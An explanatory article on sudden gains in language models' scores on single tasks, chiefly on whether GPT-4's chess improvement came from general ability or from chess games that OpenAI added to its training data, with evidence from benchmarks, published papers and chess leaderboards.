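# Sudden jumps in AI models' performance on single tasks: general ability or added training data?

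## What is a capability spike, and what can cause one?

A capability spike occurs when an AI model improves much more on one task between two releases than its overall improvement would predict. These models are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers release new versions several times a year and publish their scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Most scores rise gradually, but occasionally one jumps, and people disagree about whether the new model has become more capable in general or was trained on more data for that task. Chess is the usual example. The OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy (2026), in *From Vibe Coding to Agentic Engineering*, attributes GPT-4's improvement at chess over GPT-3.5 to chess data in the training set.

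Olmo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is an example with public training data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports scores for two generations of the model with 32 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, the score rose from 4.6% to 80.6%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, it rose from 77.1% to 86.4%, and on PopQA, which tests recall of facts, it fell from 37.2% to 30.9%. Part of the contrast arises because a model that scores 77% can gain at most 23 points, but that limit cannot explain the fall on PopQA.

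Jaggedness is the unevenness of a model's abilities across tasks at one moment, whereas a spike is a change over time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term "jagged" for systems that excel on difficult benchmarks but fail at some basic tasks. Karpathy's example is a model that can restructure a 100,000-line program but still advises a user to walk to a car wash 50 metres away, leaving the car at home. A spike can make a model's abilities more uneven if it occurs on a task the model already does well, or less uneven if it occurs on one the model does badly.

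### How developers make a model, and where they can add practice

Pretraining comes first and takes most of the time. The developer runs a very large collection of text through the model and adjusts its parameters so that it better predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word). Olmo 3 was pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, and base training took about 47 of the 56 days that Ettinger and colleagues spent on the 32-billion-parameter model. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and hasn't been trained as a chat assistant.

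Developers then shape the base model through post-training. They show it worked examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning), train it on human preferences between answers, and increasingly use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a name that *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) introduced. In this method, the model attempts tasks whose answers a program can check, such as maths problems, and training strengthens whatever led to a correct answer. Finally, the developer or whoever tests the model adds a harness, which is software that gives the model its task, manages its memory and carries out its actions.

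Developers can also add targeted data at every training stage, meaning examples or practice tasks intended to improve one domain. In pretraining, they can change the mixture of text. Many now finish base training with midtraining, a short phase on selected material, often with the explicit aim of improving particular domains. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a recipe that starts with a good general mixture and then targets the model's weakest capabilities, in that case maths and code.

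The Olmo records show how much such a patch can raise scores. For each of the 7,500 problems in the training half of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, Ettinger and colleagues generated 100 similar problems with solutions. A short trial run on an equal mix of this material and ordinary web text raised the model's MATH score by 13.2 points. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, rose by 13.9 points, even though the material imitated MATH. Both gains are measured against the model before the trial run, so a little of each may come from the extra training itself rather than the content of the new problems.

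Training data that targets some tasks can leave a model weaker at others. Ettinger and colleagues compared two midtraining mixtures, one heavy in maths, code and worked reasoning and the other heavy in question answering. The first did better on maths tests, scoring 60.8 against 27.5, but worse on multiple-choice questions outside science and technology, scoring 69.6 against 78.1. This trade-off is not inevitable, since one of the four mixtures compared in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* improved on the pretrained model in every benchmark.

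The amount of data added in post-training can be small. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that the Tülu 3 recipe used only about 10,000 prompts in its stage with verifiable rewards. That stage raised the largest Tülu 3 model's MATH score from 59.9 to 67.3, while its PopQA score barely changed, from 55.4 to 55.5. Karpathy thinks today's models peak at tasks that are both "verifiable" and ones "labs care" about, because developers build practice tasks where a program can check the answer and the skill is worth money. Outsiders can seldom confirm this for a particular product, because developers of the leading models do not publish full details of their training.

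### Five possible causes

A jump in a score can come from any of the following.

- General improvement lifts many tasks together, including the one that drew attention. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found that scores on eight of 12 tests rose steadily as their models got better at predicting text.
- Targeted data gives the model practice in one domain, as the imitation MATH problems did for Olmo.
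- Contamination is the presence of a test's own questions or answers in the training data. Ettinger and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which leaked test questions made spurious rewards work as well as true ones.
- Better elicitation brings out more of what a model can already do, through prompts, formats, tools or thinking time. In one experiment that Ettinger and colleagues cite, repairing the prompt template helped more than the reinforcement learning did.
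- An artefact of scoring makes steady progress look sudden, for instance when a test gives no credit for an answer with one wrong digit.

Targeted data, such as a hundred variations on a practice problem, is only slightly different from contamination, where the training data includes the exam question itself. To remove contamination, Ettinger and colleagues searched their midtraining data for runs of words that matched any benchmark and deleted the documents that contained them. The first version of their tool failed to remove one reading-comprehension test because of a processing error, so contamination can remain even when a team checks for it.

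The causes can also combine. Between the two Olmo generations, the developers added maths data, trained with verifiable rewards on more kinds of task and let the model write out long reasoning before answering, so the 76 points on AIME can't be attributed to any one of these changes. The question of whether such a jump came from targeted data or thinking time may have no answer, but one can still ask how much of the jump would remain if one cause were removed.

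Here, a gain reflects general ability if it also appears on tasks nobody targeted. Such gains may come from transfer, when training on one task improves performance on another. The rise on GSM8K from training on imitation MATH problems looks like transfer, but between two closely related tasks, since both are maths. Lambert and colleagues set aside "unseen" tests and did not look at the scores while they were developing Tülu 3. This guards against fitting a recipe to particular benchmarks. It is weaker evidence of general ability, because the unseen tests, such as a second maths test and a second coding test, cover the same skills that the training data targeted. Measuring ability more broadly requires many unrelated tests. From their scores, statisticians can extract a general factor, a single number per model that accounts for much of its performance across the tests. The residual is the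 difference between a model's score on one test and the score its general factor predicts.

### How scoring can turn steady progress into a jump

Suppose a model must get 20 steps right in a row to complete a task. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it succeeds about 12% of the time (0.90²⁰). If its accuracy per step rises to 97%, it succeeds about 54% of the time (0.97²⁰). The same seven-point gain from 80% to 87% would raise the success rate only from about 1% to 6%.

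| Accuracy per step | Average wrong steps out of 20 | Chance that all 20 are right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.0 | 1% |
| 87% | 2.6 | 6% |
| 90% | 2.0 | 12% |
| 97% | 0.6 | 54% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 82% |

The middle column falls in proportion to the improvement. The right-hand column, which is the score on a benchmark that counts only perfect answers, stays near zero and then rises sharply.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, used this arithmetic to challenge a popular claim. A year earlier, Jason Wei and colleagues had described "emergent abilities", which large models have, small models lack, and nobody could predict by extending the trend of the small ones. Schaeffer and colleagues started with the error per token, which falls smoothly as models grow. If that error is (N/c)^α, where N is the number of parameters, c is a positive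 constant and α is negative, then the chance of getting one token right is p = exp(−(N/c)^α), and the chance of getting L tokens right is about p^L. For long answers, p^L looks flat and then rises steeply as N grows. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that tokens are not independent, as the formula assumes, but the curves still resembled the published ones.

Schaeffer and colleagues then tested whether the scoring rule can make an ability seem to appear suddenly, using four models of the GPT-3 family on multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit numbers. The ability appeared suddenly when they scored the outputs by exact accuracy, but the same outputs improved smoothly with model size when they counted how many tokens would have to change to reach the right answer. When they generated more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance, because the shorter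 test had too few questions to detect their rare successes. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities had appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple-choice grading. They published the work in December 2023 at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, which named it an Outstanding Paper.

Wei replies in a blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, that a user who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and that partial credit for 37 is of little use to them. This seems right. The jump from 12% to 54% is real for anyone who needs all 20 steps to be correct, but it doesn't show that something inside the model changed suddenly. Wei's stronger point is that on some tasks, such as transliteration into the phonetic alphabet, the curve has a large kink even under a smooth measure.

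Du and colleagues trained more than 30 models on the same body of text and compared their test scores with their pretraining loss, the average error in predicting the next token. On four of the 12 tests, including MMLU and GSM8K, the models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. On MMLU and a similar Chinese exam, they also measured the probability the models gave to the correct answer, which has no all-or-nothing threshold, and found that it began to rise at about the same loss. General improvement can therefore produce a jump on some tests and not others with no change in the data, so an uneven gain doesn't prove that developers added training data for those tests.

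The 2023 paper's statistics also have a weakness. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, gives the example of four models of increasing size that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. Most people would call that a jump, but it falls below the threshold Schaeffer and colleagues used to count emergent abilities.

Chance also plays a part. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares small models trained on addition from different random starting points. The models fell into separate clusters, some with the ability and some without, under both a continuous measure and exact match. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) confirms the dependence on the starting point in Pythia, a set of public research models. No one knows whether chance matters this way in the largest commercial models, because developers rarely train the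 same one twice. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not all, which fairly describes where the dispute has settled.

### Elo ratings

Chess results usually come as an Elo rating, a number for playing strength in which only differences carry meaning. For a player rated R against an opponent rated R₀, the expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R₀ − R)/400)),

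where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. A player with a 200-point advantage has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.5)), about 0.76. That could mean 76 wins and 24 losses in 100 games, or 52 wins and 48 draws. Add 500 points to every player in the pool and all the predictions stay the same, so the zero of the scale depends entirely on the opponents that anchor it.

Chess ratings from different test setups are not comparable. *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) anchors its ratings to a single chess engine, Dragon 1, whose weakest level corresponds to roughly 250 on chess.com, with each higher level adding about 125 points. In its tests, the model can request the board and a list of legal moves but is not given the history of the game, and repeated invalid replies count as a loss. Under those rules, OpenAI's o3 at its low reasoning setting reached a rating of about 758.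 Removing the list of legal moves or supplying the moves played so far could change that rating even if the model stayed the same; Kolasani and colleagues found that results varied widely with the format of the prompt and conversation. A rating also combines performance on familiar positions, which are common in recorded games, with performance on unfamiliar ones, which are unlike any in those games (researchers call the two within-distribution and out-of-distribution). Two models with the same rating can therefore play very differently in unfamiliar positions.

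## Why did OpenAI's models become good at chess?

Karpathy explained GPT-4's chess ability on 20 April at AI Ascent, the investment firm Sequoia's annual meeting of founders and researchers in San Francisco (Sequoia Capital, *AI Ascent 2026*, 2026). He recalled that many people had taken the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 for general progress. In his account, someone at OpenAI had decided to add a huge amount of chess data to the pretraining set, and the model improved far more than it would have by default. In the transcript, he introduces this explanation with "I think" and calls it public information that he saw on the internet.

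Ten days later, Karpathy (2026) posted his own version of the talk, *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, which contains a cleaned transcript and a summary. An AI model produced both, and he said he had read them and found no glaring mistakes. The summary is more cautious than the talk, saying only that extra chess data "may also have been" a reason. Karpathy might know more than the public does, since his home page, *Andrej Karpathy*, lists a return to OpenAI in 2023 and 2024, where he built a team for midtraining and synthetic data. But he didn't claim inside knowledge, so the strength of his account depends on the public evidence for it.

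The summary also condenses his general view into a rough formula: capability spike ≈ verifiability × training attention × data coverage × economic value. Nobody has quantified these factors, and chess doesn't fit the formula well. A chatbot company earns little from good chess moves, and multiplying by an economic value near zero would give almost no spike, however high the other factors were, so the formula works better as a list of things to look for.

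OpenAI has confirmed that GPT-4's pretraining data contained chess games. It is harder to establish whether those games caused the improvement, because that depends on what GPT-3.5's data contained and how well each model could actually play. The public evidence on both questions starts with a model that OpenAI released six months after GPT-4.

### The model that could play

On 18 September 2023, OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a completion model that continues text as a base model does instead of replying to messages. OpenAI had trained it to follow instructions in English, and within days people online found that it could play chess.

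Getting a completion model to play chess is simple. Chess players record games in Portable Game Notation (PGN), a text format with a header that gives the players, their ratings and the result, followed by the moves, such as "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6". The user supplies the header and the moves so far, and the model's continuation is its next move. The model isn't shown a board, so to choose a legal move it must work out from the list of moves where every piece stands, whether a king is in check and whether castling is still allowed.

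In *Playing chess with large language models*, Carlini (2023) found that GPT-4 couldn't finish a game against him without making illegal moves, while gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct could beat him. The latter still played well in a few dozen games that reached positions never seen online, so it wasn't just looking up old games. He then gave it several thousand Lichess puzzles, along with the moves of the games they came from, and counted a puzzle as solved only if every move was right. It solved one puzzle rated 2600, which would be difficult for a strong player, but failed others that he considered trivial. Carlini said he didn't know why the model was good, but he guessed that most games people post online are good ones, so predicting the next move in a game record mostly means predicting a good move.

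Carlini gave no rating, but the programmer Grant Slatton had estimated the model's strength at about 1800 Elo in a widely shared post. To check that figure on a larger sample, the computer scientist Mathieu Acher collected 878 games by four OpenAI models for *Debunking the Chessboard* (2023). Most were against Stockfish, a chess engine that he weakened to levels with estimated ratings between 1300 and 2000. In others, the opponent picked legal moves at random.

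Against Stockfish, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct scored 142 points in 439 games, or 32%, if an illegal move counts as a loss. Acher's figures imply that its opponents' ratings averaged about 1830. A 32% score corresponds to a rating roughly 130 points lower, and he arrived at 1696. Leaving out the games with illegal moves raised the rating to 1743. The rating also depended on temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token. With illegal moves counted as losses, it was 1742 at temperature 0, where the model always chooses the likeliest token, and 1519 at 0.8. Acher settled on about 1750, give or take 50, and estimated that this would place the model in the top 15% of blitz players on Lichess.

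Changing the header made almost no difference. With other names and lower ratings in it, the model still reached a rating of 1752, although some people had thought it played well because the header named the world's best player. Acher also cites Boris Power, an OpenAI employee, who wrote that the rating was "around 1800". Power may have meant a different model, because the post's serial number dates it to August 2023, about five weeks before gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct came out.

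These ratings can't be compared with o3's 758, which comes from a different test setup.

Illegal moves occurred in 16% of the games against Stockfish, but few of these broke the rules of chess. In 53 of the 70 games with illegal moves, the model wrote "1-0" or the start of it, which is how a game record ends when White wins. It was nearly always playing Black. Acher checked 48 of these endings with Stockfish and found that in 44 of them Black faced a forced mate or was far behind. Game records tend to stop at such points, which is a simpler description of the model's behavior than resigning. Other failures were unfinished notation, such as a pawn promotion that didn't name the new piece. Excluding these errors, 1.4% of games contained a real violation of the rules, such as moving a piece that was shielding its king from check.

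### Was a chess engine choosing the moves?

The way the model played makes it very unlikely that OpenAI was secretly passing the positions to a chess engine, which is a natural suspicion when a program for writing English suddenly plays club-level chess.

A chess engine chooses its move from the current position, and earlier moves matter only for a few rules, such as castling rights and draws by repetition. Carlini tested whether the same was true of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. For each puzzle, he used a program to construct a legal but absurd game that ended in the same position, in which, for example, a player gives away the queen for no reason. The model solved only about half as many puzzles after these absurd games as after the real ones. He offers two explanations, both of which would make sense for a text predictor but not for an engine. The model may have predicted weak moves because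 the game so far looked like one between weak players, or the strange moves may have made it lose track of the board.

Acher's games slightly support the first explanation. He started 73 games with ten random moves before letting the model play, and it made an illegal move in only two, so strange openings alone did not make it lose track of the pieces. He couldn't measure its strength in these games because random moves usually leave one side with a large advantage.

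The model also copied moves that people play as a joke. In the Bongcloud opening, White moves the king out on the second move, which is terrible chess. When Carlini gave the model a game that began this way, it moved its own king out too. That is one of the worst replies available, but people often play it because a game with a Bongcloud is seldom serious. A chess engine would have developed its pieces and taken the advantage.

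When it was the model's turn, it also sometimes wrote something other than a move, such as the start of an annotator's comment or a clock reading. After one of Carlini's colleagues castled kingside, written "O-O", the model continued with "-O", which changed the move to queenside castling, "O-O-O". To produce all this behavior with a hidden engine, OpenAI would have had to weaken the engine, make it sensitive to the game's history and add typing errors, all for a model it sold for completing text.

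### Chat models played worse

Acher's results for the four models differ enormously.

| Model | Type | Games with an illegal move | Rating, counting illegal moves as losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | completion | 72 of 73 | too few legal games |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | chat | 28 of 30 | too few legal games |
| GPT-4 | chat | 30 of 94 | 1305 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | completion | 70 of 439 | 1696 |

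The games are against Stockfish, except that the first row also includes games against the random player.

Among the chat models, chess improved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, as Karpathy said. GPT-3.5 broke the rules in almost every game, and GPT-4 in about a third. GPT-4 was still a poor player. Its rating of 1305 is very rough because it comes from 4.5 points in 94 games, and a single extra win would have added roughly 35. Its errors were also more serious than those of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. Nearly all were impossible moves, whereas gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct had mostly ended the game or left a move unfinished. GPT-4 made these errors even though Acher's software corrected its pawn promotions and picked out its move when it wrote several.

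General improvement can't explain why a model of the older class outplayed GPT-4 by about 400 points, since GPT-4 was better at most other things. Acher considers whether chat training damaged GPT-4's chess, whether the two models had different chess data, and whether his prompts failed to bring out what GPT-4 could do. He favours the chat-training explanation and calls his results the first solid evidence that training for chat makes a model worse at a well-defined problem. That claim is too strong, because the models may differ in data, size and post-training, and comparing them can't isolate the effect of any one of these. Acher himself writes that nobody outside OpenAI knows what data either model had.

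The two completion models are easier to compare. OpenAI counted both text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct as GPT-3.5 models, and Acher could give both a plain game record to continue. The older model, text-davinci-003, could not finish a game, even against random moves. It failed after 12 moves on average, by giving moves that were correctly written but illegal. The newer model played games of up to 174 moves. The chat format can't explain this difference, because neither model used it. Something in the training must have changed, and more chess data is an obvious candidate, though OpenAI has not said what it changed.

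### What OpenAI has disclosed about its chess data

OpenAI researchers confirmed in a December 2023 paper that GPT-4's pretraining dataset included chess games in PGN, all by players rated 1800 or higher (Appendix A.2). The paper examined whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, and used chess puzzles as one of the test tasks.

The rating filter supports Karpathy's remark that someone at OpenAI decided to add the data. Game records that end up in a web crawl by accident come from players of every level, and many have no ratings. To keep only players above 1800, someone has to obtain a collection of games with ratings and choose a cutoff. The cutoff is also close to the strength Acher measured, but the two may not be related or directly comparable. The appendix is about GPT-4 and doesn't mention gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. It also doesn't specify which rating system the cutoff refers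 to, and Lichess ratings tend to run higher than those of FIDE, the international chess federation.

The same experiments show that model size mattered as well as data. The researchers used GPT-4 family models in a range of sizes, all with chess games in their pretraining. Before any training on puzzles, the larger models found the right first move more often than the smaller ones. So a jump in chess performance between two generations could come partly from more games and partly from a larger model that learned more from each game.

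The team also fine-tuned the models on up to 50,000 easy puzzles. This improved their results on the test set as a whole, but on puzzles rated 2000 or higher they did no better than before, and sometimes slightly worse. Whatever skill the models had on hard puzzles seems to have come from pretraining.

The appendix does not say how many games there were. Ryan Greenblatt, in *OpenAI seems to train on >1% chess*, found a way to estimate the share from outside. A base model learns to produce text in about the same proportions as its training data. If it starts with nothing except the marker that opens a new document, and temperature is set to 1 so that it follows its own probabilities, then the documents it writes are a rough sample of what it learned from. Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, did this with two OpenAI completion models. About 4% of the documents from davinci-002 were chess games,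 and about 1% of those from babbage-002. (Despite the name, davinci-002 is not a predecessor of text-davinci-003.)

Chess probably made up a smaller share of tokens than of documents, because game records are short. If a game takes 500 tokens and the average document 2,000, then 4% of documents comes to about 1% of tokens. Greenblatt guesses 1% or less. But 1% of a training set as large as Olmo 3's would still be 59 billion tokens, or more than 100 million 500-token games.

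The method gives only rough estimates. Those for the two models differ by a factor of four, even though OpenAI may have trained both on similar data. Greenblatt also notes that OpenAI might have added the chess in a later round of training, in which case the sample would overstate its share of the pretraining data. Neither model is GPT-4 or the GPT-3.5 behind ChatGPT. The estimate makes it likely that OpenAI regularly included chess in its training data in this period, but it doesn't show when OpenAI first did so.

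### The chat format hid some of the skill

Chat models can play better chess than they usually do, which partly explains how GPT-4 could have learned from so many games by good players and still done poorly in Acher's test.

*Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* reports that ChatGPT-3.5 played legally, and even passably, for about the first 30 moves when given a particular prompt, but could barely play a legal game without it. In one game, the human player deliberately chose bizarre opening moves to rule out memorised openings, and the model still followed the rules. The paper offers only a handful of example games and no rating, but they suggest that the 28 illegal games out of 30 in Acher's table may not be a reliable measure of what gpt-3.5-turbo had learned.

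In November 2024, the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight found that language models, including recent ones, played chess terribly, with the exception of the much older gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. It was the last completion model that OpenAI still offered, and the company described its abilities as similar to those of "GPT-3 era models". According to Willison's (2024) summary of the follow-up, Dynomight's theory is that a completion model naturally suggests good next moves, but something about recasting the task as a conversation makes the moves much worse.

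To test this, Dynomight tried different prompts with GPT-4o, a later chat model. The two changes that helped most were including three examples, each with a list of moves and a valid reply, and having the model repeat the entire game so far before giving its next move. With these changes, GPT-4o played almost as well as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct.

Neither change could have taught GPT-4o to play. Three examples contain next to no information about chess, and repeating the moves only restates what is in the prompt. But when the model writes out the game and then continues it, it is doing nearly the same thing as a completion model given a game record. GPT-4o must already have had the skill, and the usual chat prompt failed to bring it out. This is evidence against the idea that chat training had destroyed the ability, at least in GPT-4o. It is only indirect evidence about the GPT-4 of 2023, since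 OpenAI may have trained GPT-4o on different games.

The experiment doesn't show where the skill came from. A prompt can only bring out skill that a model learned in training, so a good result after better prompting is compatible with training on a large amount of chess data, and may even require it. Acher left open models such as Llama 2 and Mistral out of his test because he doubted that their developers had trained them on chess games. If he was right, no prompt would have made them play this well.

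### How much did the chess data explain?

GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games, which OpenAI selected by the strength of the players. OpenAI has not published how many games it included, when it first added them, or what chess data GPT-3.5 was trained on. The missing information about GPT-3.5 matters most, because Karpathy's claim is about a change between the two models.

At least two explanations fit the evidence. In the first, OpenAI collected chess games for GPT-4 and then reused them for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which it released half a year later under an older name. This would explain why text-davinci-003 couldn't play chess but its successor could, and Karpathy would be essentially right. In the second, GPT-3.5-class models were already trained on plenty of chess data before GPT-4, but the chat format hid their skill. GPT-4 would then have seemed better partly because a more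 capable chat model can show its skill despite an awkward prompt. ChatGPT-3.5's hidden skill fits this explanation.

The first history seems more likely, mainly because text-davinci-003 had the format that suits chess best and still failed in 72 of 73 games. At least one GPT-3.5 model therefore probably had little chess ability to bring out. But the two histories can be combined, since OpenAI may have added the games during the GPT-3.5 period, so that only some GPT-3.5 models were trained on them. In that case, "from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4" is too coarse a description to show what changed.

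Even the first history doesn't establish how much the chess data improved GPT-4's play. GPT-4 also differed from its predecessors in other ways, and the larger models in its family were better at puzzles. Researchers have since trained small models on chess games alone, which shows that game records are enough to teach a model to play, but not how much they contributed to GPT-4. Measuring that would require training the same model with and without the games and testing each version with prompts that suit it, which nobody outside OpenAI has done.

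## How well do current models play chess in unfamiliar positions?

The best current models play whole games of chess about as well as a good club player. In positions unlike those in recorded games, the models that researchers have tested play far worse, and without reasoning first, they propose illegal moves more than half the time. A model that learned chess mainly from game records should show this kind of gap, because better general reasoning should improve play in both kinds of position.

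### The present level of play

Ratings for the newest models come from an independent leaderboard, *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, as it stood in mid-November 2026. The models play each other and chess engines of known strength. Before each move, a model receives the current board and the moves so far. It gets one retry after an illegal move and forfeits the game after a second illegal move.

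| Player | Rating | 95% interval | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | 2243 | 2038–2449 | 13 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (medium) | 2025 | 1902–2148 | 36 |
| GPT-6 Astra (high) | 1996 | 1895–2096 | 61 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (high) | 1783 | 1410–2156 | 4 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | 1643 | 1545–1741 | 118 |
| GPT-5.2 (no reasoning) | 645 | 534–757 | 68 |
| Random legal moves | 400 | fixed | 2003 |

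The words in brackets are settings for how much a model reasons before it answers. The leaderboard converts GPT-6 Astra's rating to roughly 1760 on the FIDE scale. Claude Opus 5.5 has played only four games at its high setting, too few to rank it against the others.

Models play much better with reasoning. GPT-5 scores 1085 at medium reasoning effort but 201 at minimal effort, which is below the random player. The random player never forfeits through illegal moves, while GPT-5 at minimal effort makes an illegal first attempt on about one move in twelve. The strongest model without reasoning is still gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a completion model from 2023, which scores about 1,000 points higher than GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched off.

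Ratings have also moved erratically between OpenAI's releases. GPT-5.4, from March 2026, is rated 1148 at high effort. GPT-5.5, released a month later, is rated only 501 at its highest setting, and GPT-5.6 Sol, from July, is rated 1587 at high effort. The intervals around these three ratings don't overlap. Steady general progress would not produce a fall of about 650 points followed by a rise of more than 1,000, so something specific to chess or to this test probably changed. Part of the fall may come from forfeits, since GPT-5.5 made more illegal moves than GPT-5.4. OpenAI hasn't explained the difference.

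The nine highest-ranked language models are all Google's, including Gemini 3.5 Flash, from its cheaper line. Google may have given its models more chess training than its competitors did, but the lead could also come from a difference in how the models read a board or use their reasoning.

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview overtook GPT-5 to lead the LLM Chess benchmark in April 2026 with a rating of 1511, according to The Aggregate Digest, a newsletter that tracks AI leaderboards. The same model is rated 2037 or 2178 on the Lichess scale, depending on its reasoning setting. The *LLM Chess Leaderboard* uses a different scale, so the gap of more than 500 points doesn't show which test is harder for the model.

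All these games start from the normal starting position. *Chess Puzzles* (2025), a benchmark from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, instead uses 100 single positions that appear in no other source, so a memorised answer can't help, although familiar patterns can. Epoch played six random moves for each side, then let the engine Stockfish continue the game at a randomly chosen strength. It used Stockfish at full strength to find positions with a single best move that the weaker version had missed, and removed those where the best move was an obvious capture. A model receives a text description of the board and gets credit only for the exact best move.

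Epoch also gave five human players 20 of the puzzles each. Their ratings ranged from 1700 to 2400, and they solved between 40% and 75%, usually taking a few minutes per puzzle. These scores are rough because each player attempted so few puzzles, and a player rated 2035 did better than one rated 2265. When Epoch published the benchmark in December 2025, the best frontier model solved fewer than 40% of the full set, which was slightly easier than the humans' sample. That result predates GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4, so it doesn't show how well they would do.

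In October 2026, Epoch AI released version 2 of the benchmark after an audit by Generality Labs. The auditors had found that several Claude configurations often used up their token budget without submitting a move, which the benchmark had counted as a wrong answer. Version 2 instead asks a model that runs out of tokens for an immediate move. Epoch re-ran every model it could and describes the new scores as broadly similar to the old.

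### How play changes as positions become less familiar

*Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) compares play across three sets of 500 positions. It measures how familiar the positions are using the Lichess Masters database, which contains more than 2.7 million games by players rated at least 2200.

- Familiar positions appear at least 1,000 times in the database. The researchers searched outward from the starting position and stopped when they had 500, so these all come from the opening.
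- Near-familiar positions result from ten random legal moves by each side, and none of them appears in the database. Most of the pieces are still on the board, and the pawns look much as they do in a normal game.
- Unfamiliar positions consist of two kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares. The researchers discarded any position that broke the basic rules, had already ended in checkmate or stalemate, or appeared in the database.

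Normal games also reach positions that aren't in the database fairly quickly. When Pleiss and colleagues simulated 50 games with strong engine moves, the share of positions found in the database fell rapidly and was lowest at around move 30. A model that plays whole games at a rating of 2000 therefore can't be looking up all its moves, though it may still rely on patterns from similar positions.

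The models received each position in Forsyth–Edwards Notation (FEN), which describes the board row by row, with letters for pieces and digits for runs of empty squares. They had to reply with their best move, followed by an explanation of up to three sentences, so writing the explanation could not help them find the move.

To grade the moves, the researchers used centipawn loss. A centipawn is a hundredth of the value of a pawn. Stockfish evaluates the position from the player's side before and after the move, and the loss is

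loss = min(max(0, before − after), 1000).

If a player is half a pawn ahead before a move and two and a half pawns behind after it, the loss is 300 centipawns, about the value of a knight. A move that loses less than 10 centipawns is as good as the engine's own choice, one that loses 50 to 100 is a noticeable mistake, and one that loses far more than 100 is a blunder. An illegal move counts as a loss of 1,000, the same as being checkmated.

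| Model | Illegal, familiar | Illegal, near-familiar | Illegal, unfamiliar | Loss, familiar | Loss, near-familiar | Loss, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62.8% | 82.4% | 95.8% | 648 | 893 | 989 |
| GPT-4o | 14.4% | 28.0% | 67.6% | 175 | 514 | 849 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3.0% | 21.0% | 65.0% | 56 | 441 | 838 |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0% | 0% | 12.4% | 9 | 70 | 287 |
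| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% | 14 | 207 | 729 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% | 35 | 434 | 830 |

Gemini and Claude ran at their lowest reasoning settings. The GPT figures use moves given as start and target squares, such as "e2e4", while the Gemini and Claude figures use standard chess notation, so small differences between developers mean little.

Every model played worse as the positions became less familiar. Most of the loss in unfamiliar positions comes from the penalty for illegal moves. GPT-5 at minimal effort made an illegal move in 65% of these positions, which accounts for 650 of its average loss of 838 centipawns. The rest comes from its legal moves, which lost 537 centipawns on average.

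Newer models also improved mainly in familiar positions. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 at minimal effort, the average loss fell by 91% in familiar positions but only 15% in unfamiliar ones. This is what we would expect if developers had mostly added game records to the training data. But the scoring exaggerates the difference, because a model whose moves go from almost always illegal to usually illegal still has an average loss close to 1,000. The share of legal moves in unfamiliar positions rose substantially, from 4% to 35%, though nearly all of that gain came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

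Pleiss and colleagues conclude that the models lack a robust understanding of chess and rely on patterns tied to familiar positions. They consider the illegal moves their best evidence. The rules are the same in every position, so a player who knows them may need more time on a strange board but shouldn't break them more often. The researchers accept that people might also choose worse moves in unfamiliar positions, so a drop in move quality is weaker evidence.

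### Are the unfamiliar positions simply harder?

The unfamiliar positions are harder in at least one important way. In 54% of them, the player to move is in check (the king is under attack), compared with only two of the 500 familiar positions and 17 of the near-familiar ones. A player in check must deal with the attack immediately, which rules out most otherwise legal moves, so a model that overlooks the check will probably make an illegal move.

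In one of the researchers' examples, GPT-3.5 promoted a pawn and GPT-5 at minimal effort captured with a knight, but both moves were illegal because they left their king in check. Depending on the model, 57% to 97% of the illegal moves in the unfamiliar set were made in positions where the king was in check.

A model that misses a check has still failed to follow the rules, but the familiar set has too few positions in check to show whether models follow this rule better in familiar positions. Leaving out all positions in check makes the comparison fairer. GPT-4o's rate of illegal moves then rises from 32.7% in near-familiar positions to 51.7% in unfamiliar ones. The increase is smaller but still large, and every model makes more illegal moves in unfamiliar positions, so check explains only part of the difference.

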